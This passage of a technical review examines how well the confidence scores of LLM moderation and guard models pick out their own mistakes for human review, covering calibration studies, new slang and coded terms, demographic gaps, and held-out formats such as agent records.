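| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 38% |
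| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 36% |

For every model, reviewing the less confident half caught more mistakes than reviewing a random half, which would have missed 50% of them. On average, the error rate among automatic decisions fell from 26% to 15%. OLMo-2-7B's low ECE makes it look trustworthy, but the share of its mistakes that escaped review was more than twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. This was partly because Hu compared scores across benchmarks. When Hu picked the less confident half within each benchmark, OLMo's remaining error rate was 19.3% instead of 24.7%.

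Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures show how extreme the original scores were. At a temperature of 9.0, an original confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. A decision would need original odds of 9⁹, or about 390 million to one, to stay above a threshold of 0.9. A platform that kept its old threshold after this correction would probably send nearly everything to reviewers. Lowering the threshold to compensate would bring back the same mistakes.

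Liu and colleagues, who fitted each temperature on one dataset and used it on the others, saw far smaller gains from temperature scaling. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies tested different models, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, Hu's fitting and test items came from the same mix of benchmarks, whereas a platform that fits a temperature to last month's posts can't be sure next month's will resemble them.

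Averages also don't show which kind of mistake a model makes confidently. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its ECE was 0.730 on harmless items but only 0.030 on harmful ones. OLMo, by contrast, missed 54% of the harmful items, and its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. One item it allowed was a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo's pattern is more worrying for coded terms because its confidence is least reliable on the posts it should remove.

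Some of this behaviour depends on how the question is laid out. Hu's prompt asked models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's miss rate on the same set of moral judgements dropped from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Hu reports this test only for labels, but a model's preference for a letter would also affect the probabilities used to calculate its confidence.

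For all six models, the confidence the models stated in words was better calibrated than their word probabilities but worse at ranking mistakes. Hu could not include gpt-5.4-mini in the ranking tests because OpenAI's interface does not show its word probabilities. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single measure of uncertainty is reliable everywhere, and they train a second model to combine several.

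Hu also tested four guard models. On average, they were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but several missed many harms outside their documented coverage. These error rates are not forecasts for a real platform, where far fewer than half of posts are harmful.

### The same threshold on different benchmarks

A platform may use one confidence threshold for many communities. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests this with two System One models, Jev and Laya, on five benchmarks. System One models read ordinary text but return a choice and a number instead of writing an answer. The paper measures what happens when the models decide alone only if their confidence is at least 0.8. In the results below, Jev also saw up to five similar posts with the decisions that moderators or raters had made on them.

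| Task for Jev | All decisions correct | Coverage at confidence 0.8 or more | Automatic decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of six large Reddit communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Rules of Reddit communities of all sizes | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Offensive posts in the HateXplain dataset | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
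| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |

Confidence was useful in every row, because decisions above the threshold were more accurate than the full set. But the error rate above the same threshold ranged from 5.7% to 32.4% across the rows. Some of this spread reflects differences in task difficulty. Jev had to name the exact rule a post broke in the first three rows, but only had to choose between two labels in the others.

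The two Reddit rows involve the same task, so they are easier to compare. Jev's automatic decisions were 12 percentage points less accurate on the full range of communities than on the six large ones, but its coverage, the share of cases it decided alone, fell by only four points. The broader test also drew its example posts from a smaller pool, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. However, in a separate test on the six large communities with a similarly restricted pool, a version of Jev that received longer inputs was still right on 81.2% of its automatic decisions.

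Laya's confidence was much less useful. On the Bluesky posts, Laya was right 66.0% of the time overall and 63.4% of the time when its confidence was 0.8 or more, so sending its less confident decisions to reviewers would have left a slightly higher error rate among the rest. On the six large Reddit communities, only 2.0% of its decisions reached 0.8. A platform using this threshold would have sent nearly everything to reviewers, and about half of the few automatic decisions would still have been wrong.

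### Mistakes about a small group

Confidence can pick out errors very well on average and still fail for one group of posts. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from English-language news sites. The model misjudged 1,070 of 20,000 test comments (5.35%). When it deferred the 30% it was least confident about, 105 errors remained among the other 14,000 comments (0.75%). Reviewers would have found the other 965 errors by reading the 6,000 deferred comments.

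The error rate among automatic decisions was much higher for the 276 comments that mention white people. Surana states that it stayed at 14% or more at every level of coverage, although the paper's table of differences between groups implies about 12% at 70% coverage. Both figures are rough because the group is small. If the model decided 70% of these comments without human review, an error rate of 14% would mean 27 mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 19%. Even the lower end of that interval is more than ten times the overall error rate.

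Sending uncertain decisions to reviewers catches only the mistakes that a model is unsure about. A classifier can learn that words for groups of people often appear in abuse, and then treat those words as evidence of abuse. Surana's model gave a toxicity score of 0.91 to a harmless comment that someone's skin was "white like the Clintons", and 0.88 to one condemning Nazis. Reviewers would see these comments only after all the decisions the model was less confident about.

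False alarms like these cannot be the whole explanation, because only 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people, or about one comment, scored above 0.9. Many of the other mistakes that remain must be harmless comments with less extreme scores, or toxic comments that the model scored as safe. The platform would publish those toxic comments without anyone looking, as it would the advertisement for zibs.

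Deferral worked much better for comments about Muslims, women and men. At 80% coverage, the error rate for each of these groups was within about one percentage point of the rate for comments that mention no group.

Overall calibration did not reveal the problem. The model's ECE was 0.013, and the best temperature was 1.0, which leaves every score unchanged. Within the groups, ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.144. Small samples exaggerate such differences. With only 83 comments about Jewish people spread over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. Hu pooled results across benchmarks to reduce this bias. The error rates after deferral are better evidence of the problem because they don't depend on bins.

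Surana also tried two training methods meant to treat groups more fairly. The first gave more weight to comments from small groups. The resulting model was better at ranking harmless comments about every group below toxic ones, but it scored 3.8% of the harmless comments about white people above 0.99, while the standard model scored none of them that high. The second method focused on whichever group the model was doing worst on. As the resulting model deferred more comments to human review, the error rate among its remaining automatic decisions rose. Both methods changed which mistakes the model was confident about, so a platform that retrains a model has to retest its routing to human review as well as its labels.

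### Contested comments and costly mistakes

Some comments deserve human review because people disagree about them. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether a model's low confidence could be used to identify these comments. Yadav ran an unnamed commercial System One model on 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The comments to be identified were the quarter on which raters were most divided.

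The System One model's confidence did not pick out errors for human review. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 of a random order, while a simple classifier trained on the same dataset reached 0.70. Many of the System One model's scores were also far too high. When it returned a toxicity score of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters agreed that the comment was toxic, so a sarcastic comment could divide the raters and still receive a score near 1.

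The same confidence scores were more helpful for reducing costly mistakes. Yadav assigned a cost of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a human review. If *p* is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, the expected costs are

leave up: 5*p*

remove: 1 − *p*

Removing a comment and leaving it up have the same expected loss, 0.83, when *p* is 1/6, or about 0.17. Review has an expected loss of 0.5, so it saves 0.33 at that point. At *p* = 0.5, removal also has an expected loss of 0.5, so review saves nothing. With these losses, review is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the most evenly disputed comments are at the upper edge of that range.

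Yadav summarised the cost across all levels of coverage in one number, where lower is better. The number was 0.504 when comments were chosen for review by the model's confidence, 0.546 when they were chosen at random, and 0.417 when they were chosen perfectly. Confidence also did better than another signal, based on sub-questions, in 12 of 15 combinations of costs.

This success was largely a coincidence. The model overstated toxicity so much that a score of 0.5, its point of lowest confidence, corresponded to only about 24% of raters judging a comment toxic. That is close to the 17% threshold at which the action with the lower expected loss changes. After Yadav corrected the scores to match the raters, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 did slightly worse than chance, at 0.554. Choosing those nearest the 17% threshold brought the result back to 0.504. A platform that improves its calibration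 but keeps sending reviewers the comments scored nearest 0.5 could therefore make its routing worse.

These results are about contested content, not new content, so a signal that finds disputed jokes may do nothing for the advertisement for zibs.

Yadav also compared the System One model with 14 more capable models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 56 comments. Their ECEs ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, and the System One model's was 0.155. More capable models can be better calibrated, but 56 comments are too few to rank them reliably, and Yadav did not test which of their mistakes would be sent to reviewers based on their confidence.

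### Tests on a second dataset

In 2021, Kivlichan and colleagues came closer to the problem of changing content by testing trained models on a different dataset. They trained versions of the language model BERT on discussions between Wikipedia editors from 2004 to 2015, then tested them on comments posted to news sites from 2015 to 2017. They chose the news comments partly because these contain more new words and deliberate misspellings.

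Two measures evaluate the model and its reviewers together. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong, and review effectiveness is the share of all the model's mistakes that reviewers catch. In Surana's experiment, reviewing 30% of comments had an efficiency of 16% and an effectiveness of 90%. A platform with few reviewers needs high efficiency, but only effectiveness shows what share of the model's mistakes get past them.

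The move to news comments gave contradictory results for the standard model:

| Measure | Wikipedia | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Error ranking, area under precision-recall curve | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Error ranking, AUROC | 0.923 | 0.941 |

The model became much worse at recognising toxic comments, yet its accuracy and calibration improved, so a platform tracking only accuracy and ECE would have thought the move to news comments had gone well. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of toxic comments, which make up about 2.5% of the news data and 9.6% of the Wikipedia data. A model that allowed every news comment would have been right about 97.5% of the time, more often than the trained model.

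The experiment shows a large loss in recognising toxicity, but it does not establish that confidence became worse at finding the model's mistakes. The paper describes the fall in the precision-recall measure as a drop in the quality of the model's uncertainty, but it may instead reflect a lower error rate. A random order scores about the same as the error rate on this measure, and that rate fell from 7.7% to 3.7%. The AUROC, which does not depend on how common mistakes are, rose slightly.

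Better estimates of uncertainty made little difference. On news comments, all five methods tested, including averages over ten separately trained models, scored between 0.35 and 0.37 on the precision-recall measure. The order in which reviewers read comments mattered more than the method. Ranking by uncertainty usually worked better than ranking by toxicity, but it lost that advantage when reviewers could read a large share of the comments. On the news data, the advantage disappeared at a smaller share.

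Surana's test on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, showed a more severe failure. The AUROC for recognising toxicity fell from 0.940 on news comments to 0.564, barely better than chance. Some of the fall probably comes from a change in the labels. Surana counted a HateXplain post as toxic only if most raters had called it hate speech, so posts that were merely offensive counted as harmless. A toxicity classifier that flagged those posts would have been doing what it had learned to do. Surana did not measure deferral on HateXplain, so the result does not show how well confidence picks out errors there.

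AUROC does not always fall sharply when the dataset changes. Yadav's System One model had an AUROC of 0.79 on news comments and 0.81 on 7,599 comments from another platform, where the raters had been looking for hate speech. Its ECE was 0.25 on the first set and 0.29 on the second. Unlike Surana's classifier, it was not trained on labels from the first dataset, so there was less reason for its AUROC to drop on the second.

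### New words in old datasets

None of these datasets isolates the effect of new words. Surana split one collection of comments at random, so the training and test comments come from the same sites and years, and any slang common in one part is probably common in the other. Kivlichan and colleagues used later comments for their second test, but the site, the topics and the share of toxic comments also differed. They report no separate result for comments with new words.

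Older datasets also become easier for newer models. A word that was new on a news site in 2017 may be ordinary vocabulary for a model trained in 2026. Its training data may also include the test comments, as Yadav warns about Civil Comments. In Hu's benchmark, two of the guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the tests sharing their names. Results on such datasets can make a model seem more dependable than it would be on today's posts.

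The labels can be wrong about coded terms, too. If none of the raters knows "zibs", they will all mark the advertisement as harmless. A model that confidently allows it then counts as correct, and one that sends it to a reviewer counts as too cautious. The disagreement that Yadav measures would be zero, because the raters all made the same mistake.

Fixed datasets are still useful for ruling models out. If a model's confidence is poor at separating mistakes from correct decisions on familiar posts, as Laya's is, a platform has little reason to rely on it for unfamiliar ones. A good result is harder to interpret, because confident mistakes about a rare code word barely change the overall error rate.

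A more direct test would use pairs of posts that differ in only one word, such as the same advertisement with "vapes" and with "zibs". People who know both words would label the posts, and the researcher would record the model's confidence in each decision and whether the decision was right.

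## Tests on new slang and changing language

Researchers test models on changing language in two main ways. One is a dated split, where they train a model on earlier posts and test it on later ones. The other is a word swap, where they replace one word in a post with a newer word that has the same meaning and check whether the model's decision changes.

Splitting data by date tests a model on real posts, but the topics, the share of harmful posts and the moderators' standards can change along with the vocabulary. Swapping a new word into a post changes only that word, but it can produce sentences nobody would write, and the new word often has nothing to do with harm. Researchers could record the model's confidence with either method, but the main studies of new slang recorded only labels.

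### Lost accuracy and overconfidence

A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model is overconfident. Suppose two models each judge 100 banned vape advertisements, and reviewers check decisions that fall below a confidence threshold. Sellers then start calling vapes "zibs", and both models become less accurate.

| | Both models, "vapes" | Cautious model, "zibs" | Overconfident model, "zibs" |
|---|---|---|---|
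| Correct decisions out of 100 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Automatic decisions | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 5% | 37.5% |

A study that counted only correct labels would find the same drop in accuracy for both models, from 90% to 60%. But the cautious model's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, so it sends 60 advertisements to reviewers instead of 20. The platform needs more reviewers, but routing still works. The overconfident model sends no more advertisements to reviewers than before and publishes 30 banned ones without review.

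Word-swap results also leave out the model's confidence. If a model changes its decision from "remove" to "allow", its harm score has dropped below 0.5, but the new score could be 0.45, which goes to review, or 0.03, which does not. The model's confidence can also change a lot, for example from 0.97 to 0.55, while its decision stays the same.

### A newspaper's comments before and during the pandemic

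*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), an early study that split its data by date, shows the difference between gradual and abrupt decline. It used about 256,000 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5% of them.

Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year and another on an equal number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

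F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on the first year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

Up to February, the classifier with older training data trailed the other by at most about five points. In March it lost nearly seven points, while the other improved slightly. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments of January and February and 3,019 times in those of March and April. Both classifiers also declined more slowly over the full eight months. Justen and colleagues suggest that even the classifier with newer training data relied too much on old comments, since only about a third of its training data came from the test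 period.

In another test, they divided the comments into five consecutive four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but little or not at all when the test comments were older. This suggests that the classifiers struggled mainly with material that had not existed when they were trained, rather than with any difference between periods.

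The study is now mostly of historical interest because its classifiers counted frequent words and phrases, and had no information about a word beyond what was in the training comments. Language models start with a much larger vocabulary, but their performance can still drop over time. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which a version of BERT lost 0.227 in F1 over six months of tweets. Their own study did not record confidence, so it cannot show whether the pandemic comments would have gone to reviewers.

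### Dated posts and newer models

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on 20 models, from small open models to GPT-4o and two commercial moderation services. They recorded the models' labels but not their confidence. The models are now old; GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 3,000 Reddit posts, written between 2017 and 2022, from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks and asked each model to label each one "respectful" or "toxic". The models' training data already covered most of those years, so the test only partly measures how they handle language newer than their training data. GPT-4o had the best average result, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its F1 on harmless posts was 0.74 in both 2017 and 2022. Most of the other models also got worse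 on hateful posts, and many improved on harmless ones. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as a political insult instead of a kind of ham.

Much of GPT-4o's decline probably has a simpler cause, because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. The results of FLAN-T5-small, a small open model, reveal the change. It never correctly flagged a hateful post and almost certainly called everything respectful. For such a model, precision on harmless posts equals their share of the sample, *q*, and recall is 1, so

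F1 on harmless posts = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

FLAN-T5-small's F1 on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. These scores give a harmless share *q* of about 0.50 and 0.71, so the hateful share fell from about half to about 29%. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of the posts a model flags, so F1 on hateful posts falls even if the model is as likely as before to flag each kind of post.

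These shares and GPT-4o's two F1 values for each year are enough to estimate its error rates. It caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, the new mix of posts alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.64. These rough estimates give little support to the idea that GPT-4o missed more hate speech as the language changed.

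The comparison with fixed benchmarks is more convincing. Di Bonaventura and colleagues included four versions of the language model RoBERTa, trained in successive rounds on posts that people had written to fool it. From the first version to the last, F1 on HateCheck, a fixed set of test sentences about hate speech, rose from 0.62 to 0.95, while average F1 on the dated posts went from 0.60 to 0.59. Across all 20 models, those that ranked high on a fixed benchmark did not reliably rank high on either of the changing-language tests. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and with so few models, none was clearly different from zero.

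### Swapping in a newer word

The word-swap test in the same paper used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. One sentence in each pair used a word or phrase that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling", and the other replaced it with a more familiar expression. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 14.9% of pairs and GPT-4o in 9.4%.

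A low rate of label changes is not always a good sign. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label, because it gave every sentence the same one. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, changed its label on only 2.9% of pairs and also had the highest F1.

The test provides less evidence about hidden harm than one would expect from the number of pairs. By a calculation like the earlier one, only about 6% of the sentences, or about 20 pairs, are hateful. Most of the label changes must therefore involve harmless sentences, where a new word either triggered a false alarm or removed one.

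It is also unclear how many of the changes happened because the words were new. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data end in September 2021, so words from 2022 should have been less familiar to it than words from 2020. But it changed its label on 12.4% of the pairs in both groups, and on 21.8% of the pairs with words from 2021. Models can also change their decisions when a sentence is reworded in familiar language. To separate the two effects, the test would have needed a third version of each sentence with an ordinary synonym.

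### Coded language and new meanings

Studies from 2026 use newer models, but most measure whether a model notices or understands coded language, not whether it makes the right moderation decision. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts written between October 2025 and May 2026. The models had to decide whether each post contained a coded expression, and about 45% of the posts did.

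GPT-5.4 was right on 78.5% of posts when it received only basic instructions and a few examples. This rose to 84.3% when the instructions also included a taxonomy of 11 ways in which people hide a meaning and readers recover it. Without the taxonomy, the model found 80% of the posts with altered spellings, but only 56% of those in which a familiar expression had taken on a new agreed meaning, like the earlier example of "pigeons" as an insult. With the taxonomy, it found 94% and 71% respectively.

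Recent posts may not contain new codes. Firoozfar and colleagues found many of their posts by searching for terms from earlier studies, so their data probably overrepresents codes that researchers already knew. They did not record confidence, and they warn against using their detector as an automatic moderation rule. People also use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects safely, so a model could correctly label a post as coded with high confidence and still be unable to determine whether it is harmful.

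The same models did worse on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews, about half of them coded. GPT-5.4 was right on 58.3% without the taxonomy and 70.0% with it. The reviews came from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of how Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews that look positive or neutral. The researchers read a sample of 5,391 reviews themselves and found coded language in only 19.

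In a test much like a word swap, Wan and colleagues also asked five models to predict a review's star rating from its original text, from a version with the coded words translated into plain Chinese, and from a version with those words blanked out. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.68 on the originals, 0.55 on the plain versions and 0.65 on the blanked ones. Translating or blanking out the words reduced error more for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which had errors of 1.30, 0.89 and 0.93.

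Three of the five models predicted ratings less accurately when words were coded than when they were blanked out. Unlike a blank, a coded word can suggest a wrong meaning. A model that interprets a coded word wrongly may well be confident in that interpretation, but Wan and colleagues did not measure confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted ratings about equally well from the coded and plain versions, so not every model has this difficulty. The reviews date from 2022 or earlier, and some of the codes may be in newer models' training data.

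*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (2025) compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 with users aged 11 to 14, parents and professional moderators on 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. According to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*, a school student named Mehta collected the phrases with help from 24 friends. Some, such as "let him cook", can be encouraging or mocking depending on the context, so they can be ambiguous even to a reader who knows them. The study tested whether people and models understood a phrase, recognised its context and saw possible risks, none of which measures confidence.

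A future test could use *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a list of 19 English words that have both a derogatory and a harmless sense, such as "snowflake" and "curry". A good moderation model should allow a post about snowflakes on a window, and it should be less confident when a sentence could have either sense. Franzese and colleagues did not test any moderation models, so they report no error rates or confidence levels. Because the words are well established, the list can show how a model handles words with two meanings, but not how it handles new meanings.

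### Words coined after a model's training

Large models may already know most new slang because they have read so much of the internet. The best way to check is to compare how well a model knows words coined before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) did this for 21 models and more than 2,000 recent Korean words, each with the year of its first known use.

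The objection is partly right about older words. When the models were given only the word, Gemini 3 Flash correctly defined 65% of the words from before its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol 58% and Claude Sonnet 5 41%. For words from after their cutoffs, the figures were 26%, 20% and 11%. Partly correct definitions counted as wrong, and the models that reason before answering ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

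Results for the words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web show how knowledge spreads from one generation of models to the next.

| First known use | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (cutoff February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37% | 65% | 69% |
| 2022 | 7% | 46% | 56% |
| 2024 | 8% | 28% | 57% |
| 2025 | 3% | 23% | 42% |
| 2026 | 4% | 24% | 26% |

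GPT-5.6 Sol defined twice as many of the words from 2024 as GPT-5 did. On words from 2026, it was barely ahead, even though GPT-5's training data end more than a year before those words appeared. GPT-5 presumably worked out most of the 2026 words it got right from their parts, as a reader could with "doomscrolling". Switching to a newer model therefore helps a platform a lot with last year's slang but much less with this month's.

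Models also struggle with words from just before their training cutoff. Kim and colleagues found that five models could each define only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. Models did better on words that appeared in more documents, and better on older words even when the number of mentions was similar. Both patterns put coded terms at a disadvantage, since these terms often circulate in small groups and users may drop them once outsiders catch on. Coded terms are also less likely to have parts that reveal their meaning.

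Seeing one example sentence raised the 13 commercial models' average score for defining words from after their cutoffs from 11% to 31%. When the models only had to choose which of four words fitted a sentence, they were right 83% of the time. A moderation model's task is closer to this choice than to writing a definition, so the low definition scores probably overstate how often a model would misjudge a post. However, the example sentences show ordinary use, and somebody who wants to hide a sale may give as few clues as possible.

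The benchmark also leaves out old words with new meanings, because the new meanings are hard to date. It does not record confidence; the closest it comes is letting models answer "don't know", which it scores as wrong. A model that gave this answer for every unfamiliar word would therefore get the same score as one that invented a plausible definition each time, although the first would be ideal for routing and the second would be dangerous.

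### An experiment that would measure confidence

No published test appears to report a moderation model's confidence on terms sorted by when people coined them. The closest moderation test, by Kivlichan and colleagues, used news comments but did not analyze new words separately.

Studies outside moderation have measured confidence on unfamiliar or reworded language. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in languages with little available data, even though the training did not include those languages or improve accuracy in them. This shows that confidence can rise without any gain in knowledge, but a rare language differs from a new word in a familiar one.

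*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ways of estimating confidence when the wording of questions and answers varies. On one set of factual questions, a method based on attention (the weights the model gives to different parts of a text) had an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.61. Using the likelihood of the model's answer as the confidence estimate gave an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. A test on new slang would have to report both calibration and error ranking.

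Such a test could extend the earlier pair of advertisements, for vapes and for zibs, to five versions:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "Vapes, ten each, collection only" | Decision and confidence on a familiar banned product |
| "E-cigarettes, ten each, collection only" | The effect of rewording alone |
| "Zibs, ten each, collection only" | The effect of the coded term |
| The same post with an unfamiliar harmless brand name | Whether the model distrusts every new word |
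| "Mugs, ten each, collection only" | False alarms on a familiar harmless product |

A model that has never seen either word has almost no basis for telling the zibs from the harmless brand. The best it can do is lower its confidence on both, so both go to review. The fourth version therefore shows how many harmless posts reviewers have to read because the model is cautious.

The researchers would repeat this with many terms in three groups: coined before the model's cutoff, coined after it, and invented for the test. Real terms come with realistic posts, but people may have used a word for some time before anyone recorded it, so only the invented terms are certain to be new.

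The researchers would first set the thresholds on older posts, as a platform has to, and then compare coverage and selective risk across the three groups. They would also mix the new posts with ordinary ones, because reviewers' time is limited. Reviewers may never see a wrong decision about zibs with a confidence of 0.8 if thousands of familiar posts score lower.

The precision of a measured error rate depends more on the number of terms tested than on the number of posts. If 20 of 200 automatic decisions are wrong, the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. But that interval assumes the 200 decisions are independent. If the posts contain only five coded terms, with 40 posts for each, a model that misunderstands one term may get all 40 of those posts wrong, so the true uncertainty is much greater.

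## Tests on harm types, policies and formats outside training

Researchers can simulate a new kind of harm with a held-out test, in which they keep some material out of a model's training data and then test the model on it. Moderation studies hold out three things, shown here with invented examples.

| Held out | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| A harm category | Insults, threats and nudity | Advertisements for fake concert tickets |
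| A written policy | A rule that allows film spoilers | A rule that bans them |
| A format | Scams in single posts | The same scams spread over a long chat |

Holding out a harm category from training comes closest to simulating a new harm. A test with a new policy may use entirely familiar posts and change only the right answers. A test with a new format keeps the harm and the rule the same.

A guard model may do worse on held-out material only because that material is harder, so a good test also includes people or models that had no training advantage on either the held-out material or the rest. Researchers can keep ticket fraud out of a guard model's training examples, but the underlying language model's training data probably covered it many times. Held-out tests may therefore underestimate how hard it is to detect a harm that is new to everyone.

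### Calibration on new formats and policies

*UniGuard* tests confidence as well as labels on unfamiliar material. It starts from Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small guard model trained on user prompts and chatbot responses. On eight tests in those two formats, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.1% and 9.3%.

The researchers then used three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains records of AI agents at work, including the tools they used and the results. PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with a policy. Qwen3Guard-0.6B's ECE rose to between 39.5% and 49.2%. Its F1 was only 0.10 on ATBench and 0.04 on PolicyGuardBench, so it probably labeled nearly everything safe with high confidence.

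Five other public guard models also did badly on at least one of the three. The table gives their ECE.

| Guard model | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Prompts and responses | 35.0% | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts and responses | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| AgentDoG | Agent records | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
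| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations by agents | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| DynaGuard | Policies written by users | 22.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% |

Every model's expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 30% on at least one test set. PolicyGuard-4B's ECE was 15.2% on its own benchmark but 45.0% on agent records without a policy. DynaGuard, which takes a written policy as part of its input, had an ECE of 45.7% on another group's policies.

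Unfamiliarity does not explain all the results in the table. PolicyGuard-4B was better calibrated on DynaBench than on its own benchmark. AgentDoG had the highest F1 on agent records, the format it was built for, but still had an ECE of 33.6% there. PolicyGuardBench also requires an ordinary guard model to judge an agent record under an unfamiliar policy, so its results can't separate the effect of the format from that of the policy.

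Agent records are quite different from social media posts, so these percentages are not estimates of what a platform would see. But they show that good calibration on familiar material can disappear when the input format changes. A platform that extends its post classifier to private chats or live-stream transcripts would have reason to recheck its thresholds.

### Training on several versions of each case

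To improve the model, the researchers had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, agent records and records of several agents working together. With the original prompts and responses, this gave about 8,500 examples. They then trained Qwen3Guard-0.6B on these examples to label each version correctly and to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. A third training goal concerned confidence.

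Let *c* be the model's confidence in its decision on one version of a case, and let *r* be the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of that case. The training penalty is

0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.97 on a prompt but gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 when the same case appears as an agent record. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.32², or about 0.020. If the two numbers were swapped, the penalty would be about 0.010. The researchers penalise overconfidence twice as heavily because an underconfident decision can still go to a reviewer.

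This penalty term does not depend on whether the model labels the first version correctly. If the model is wrong on the first version with a confidence of 0.97 but assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the other versions, the penalty is zero, and only the ordinary labelling objective corrects the mistake. The model learns to be less confident about cases that it handles inconsistently across formats.

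The next table averages the results over the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Version of the model | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 0.24 | 43.4% |
| All three goals (UniGuard-0.6B) | 0.69 | 7.9% |
| Without the confidence goal | 0.69 | 30.0% |
| Without the similarity goal | 0.48 | 8.4% |
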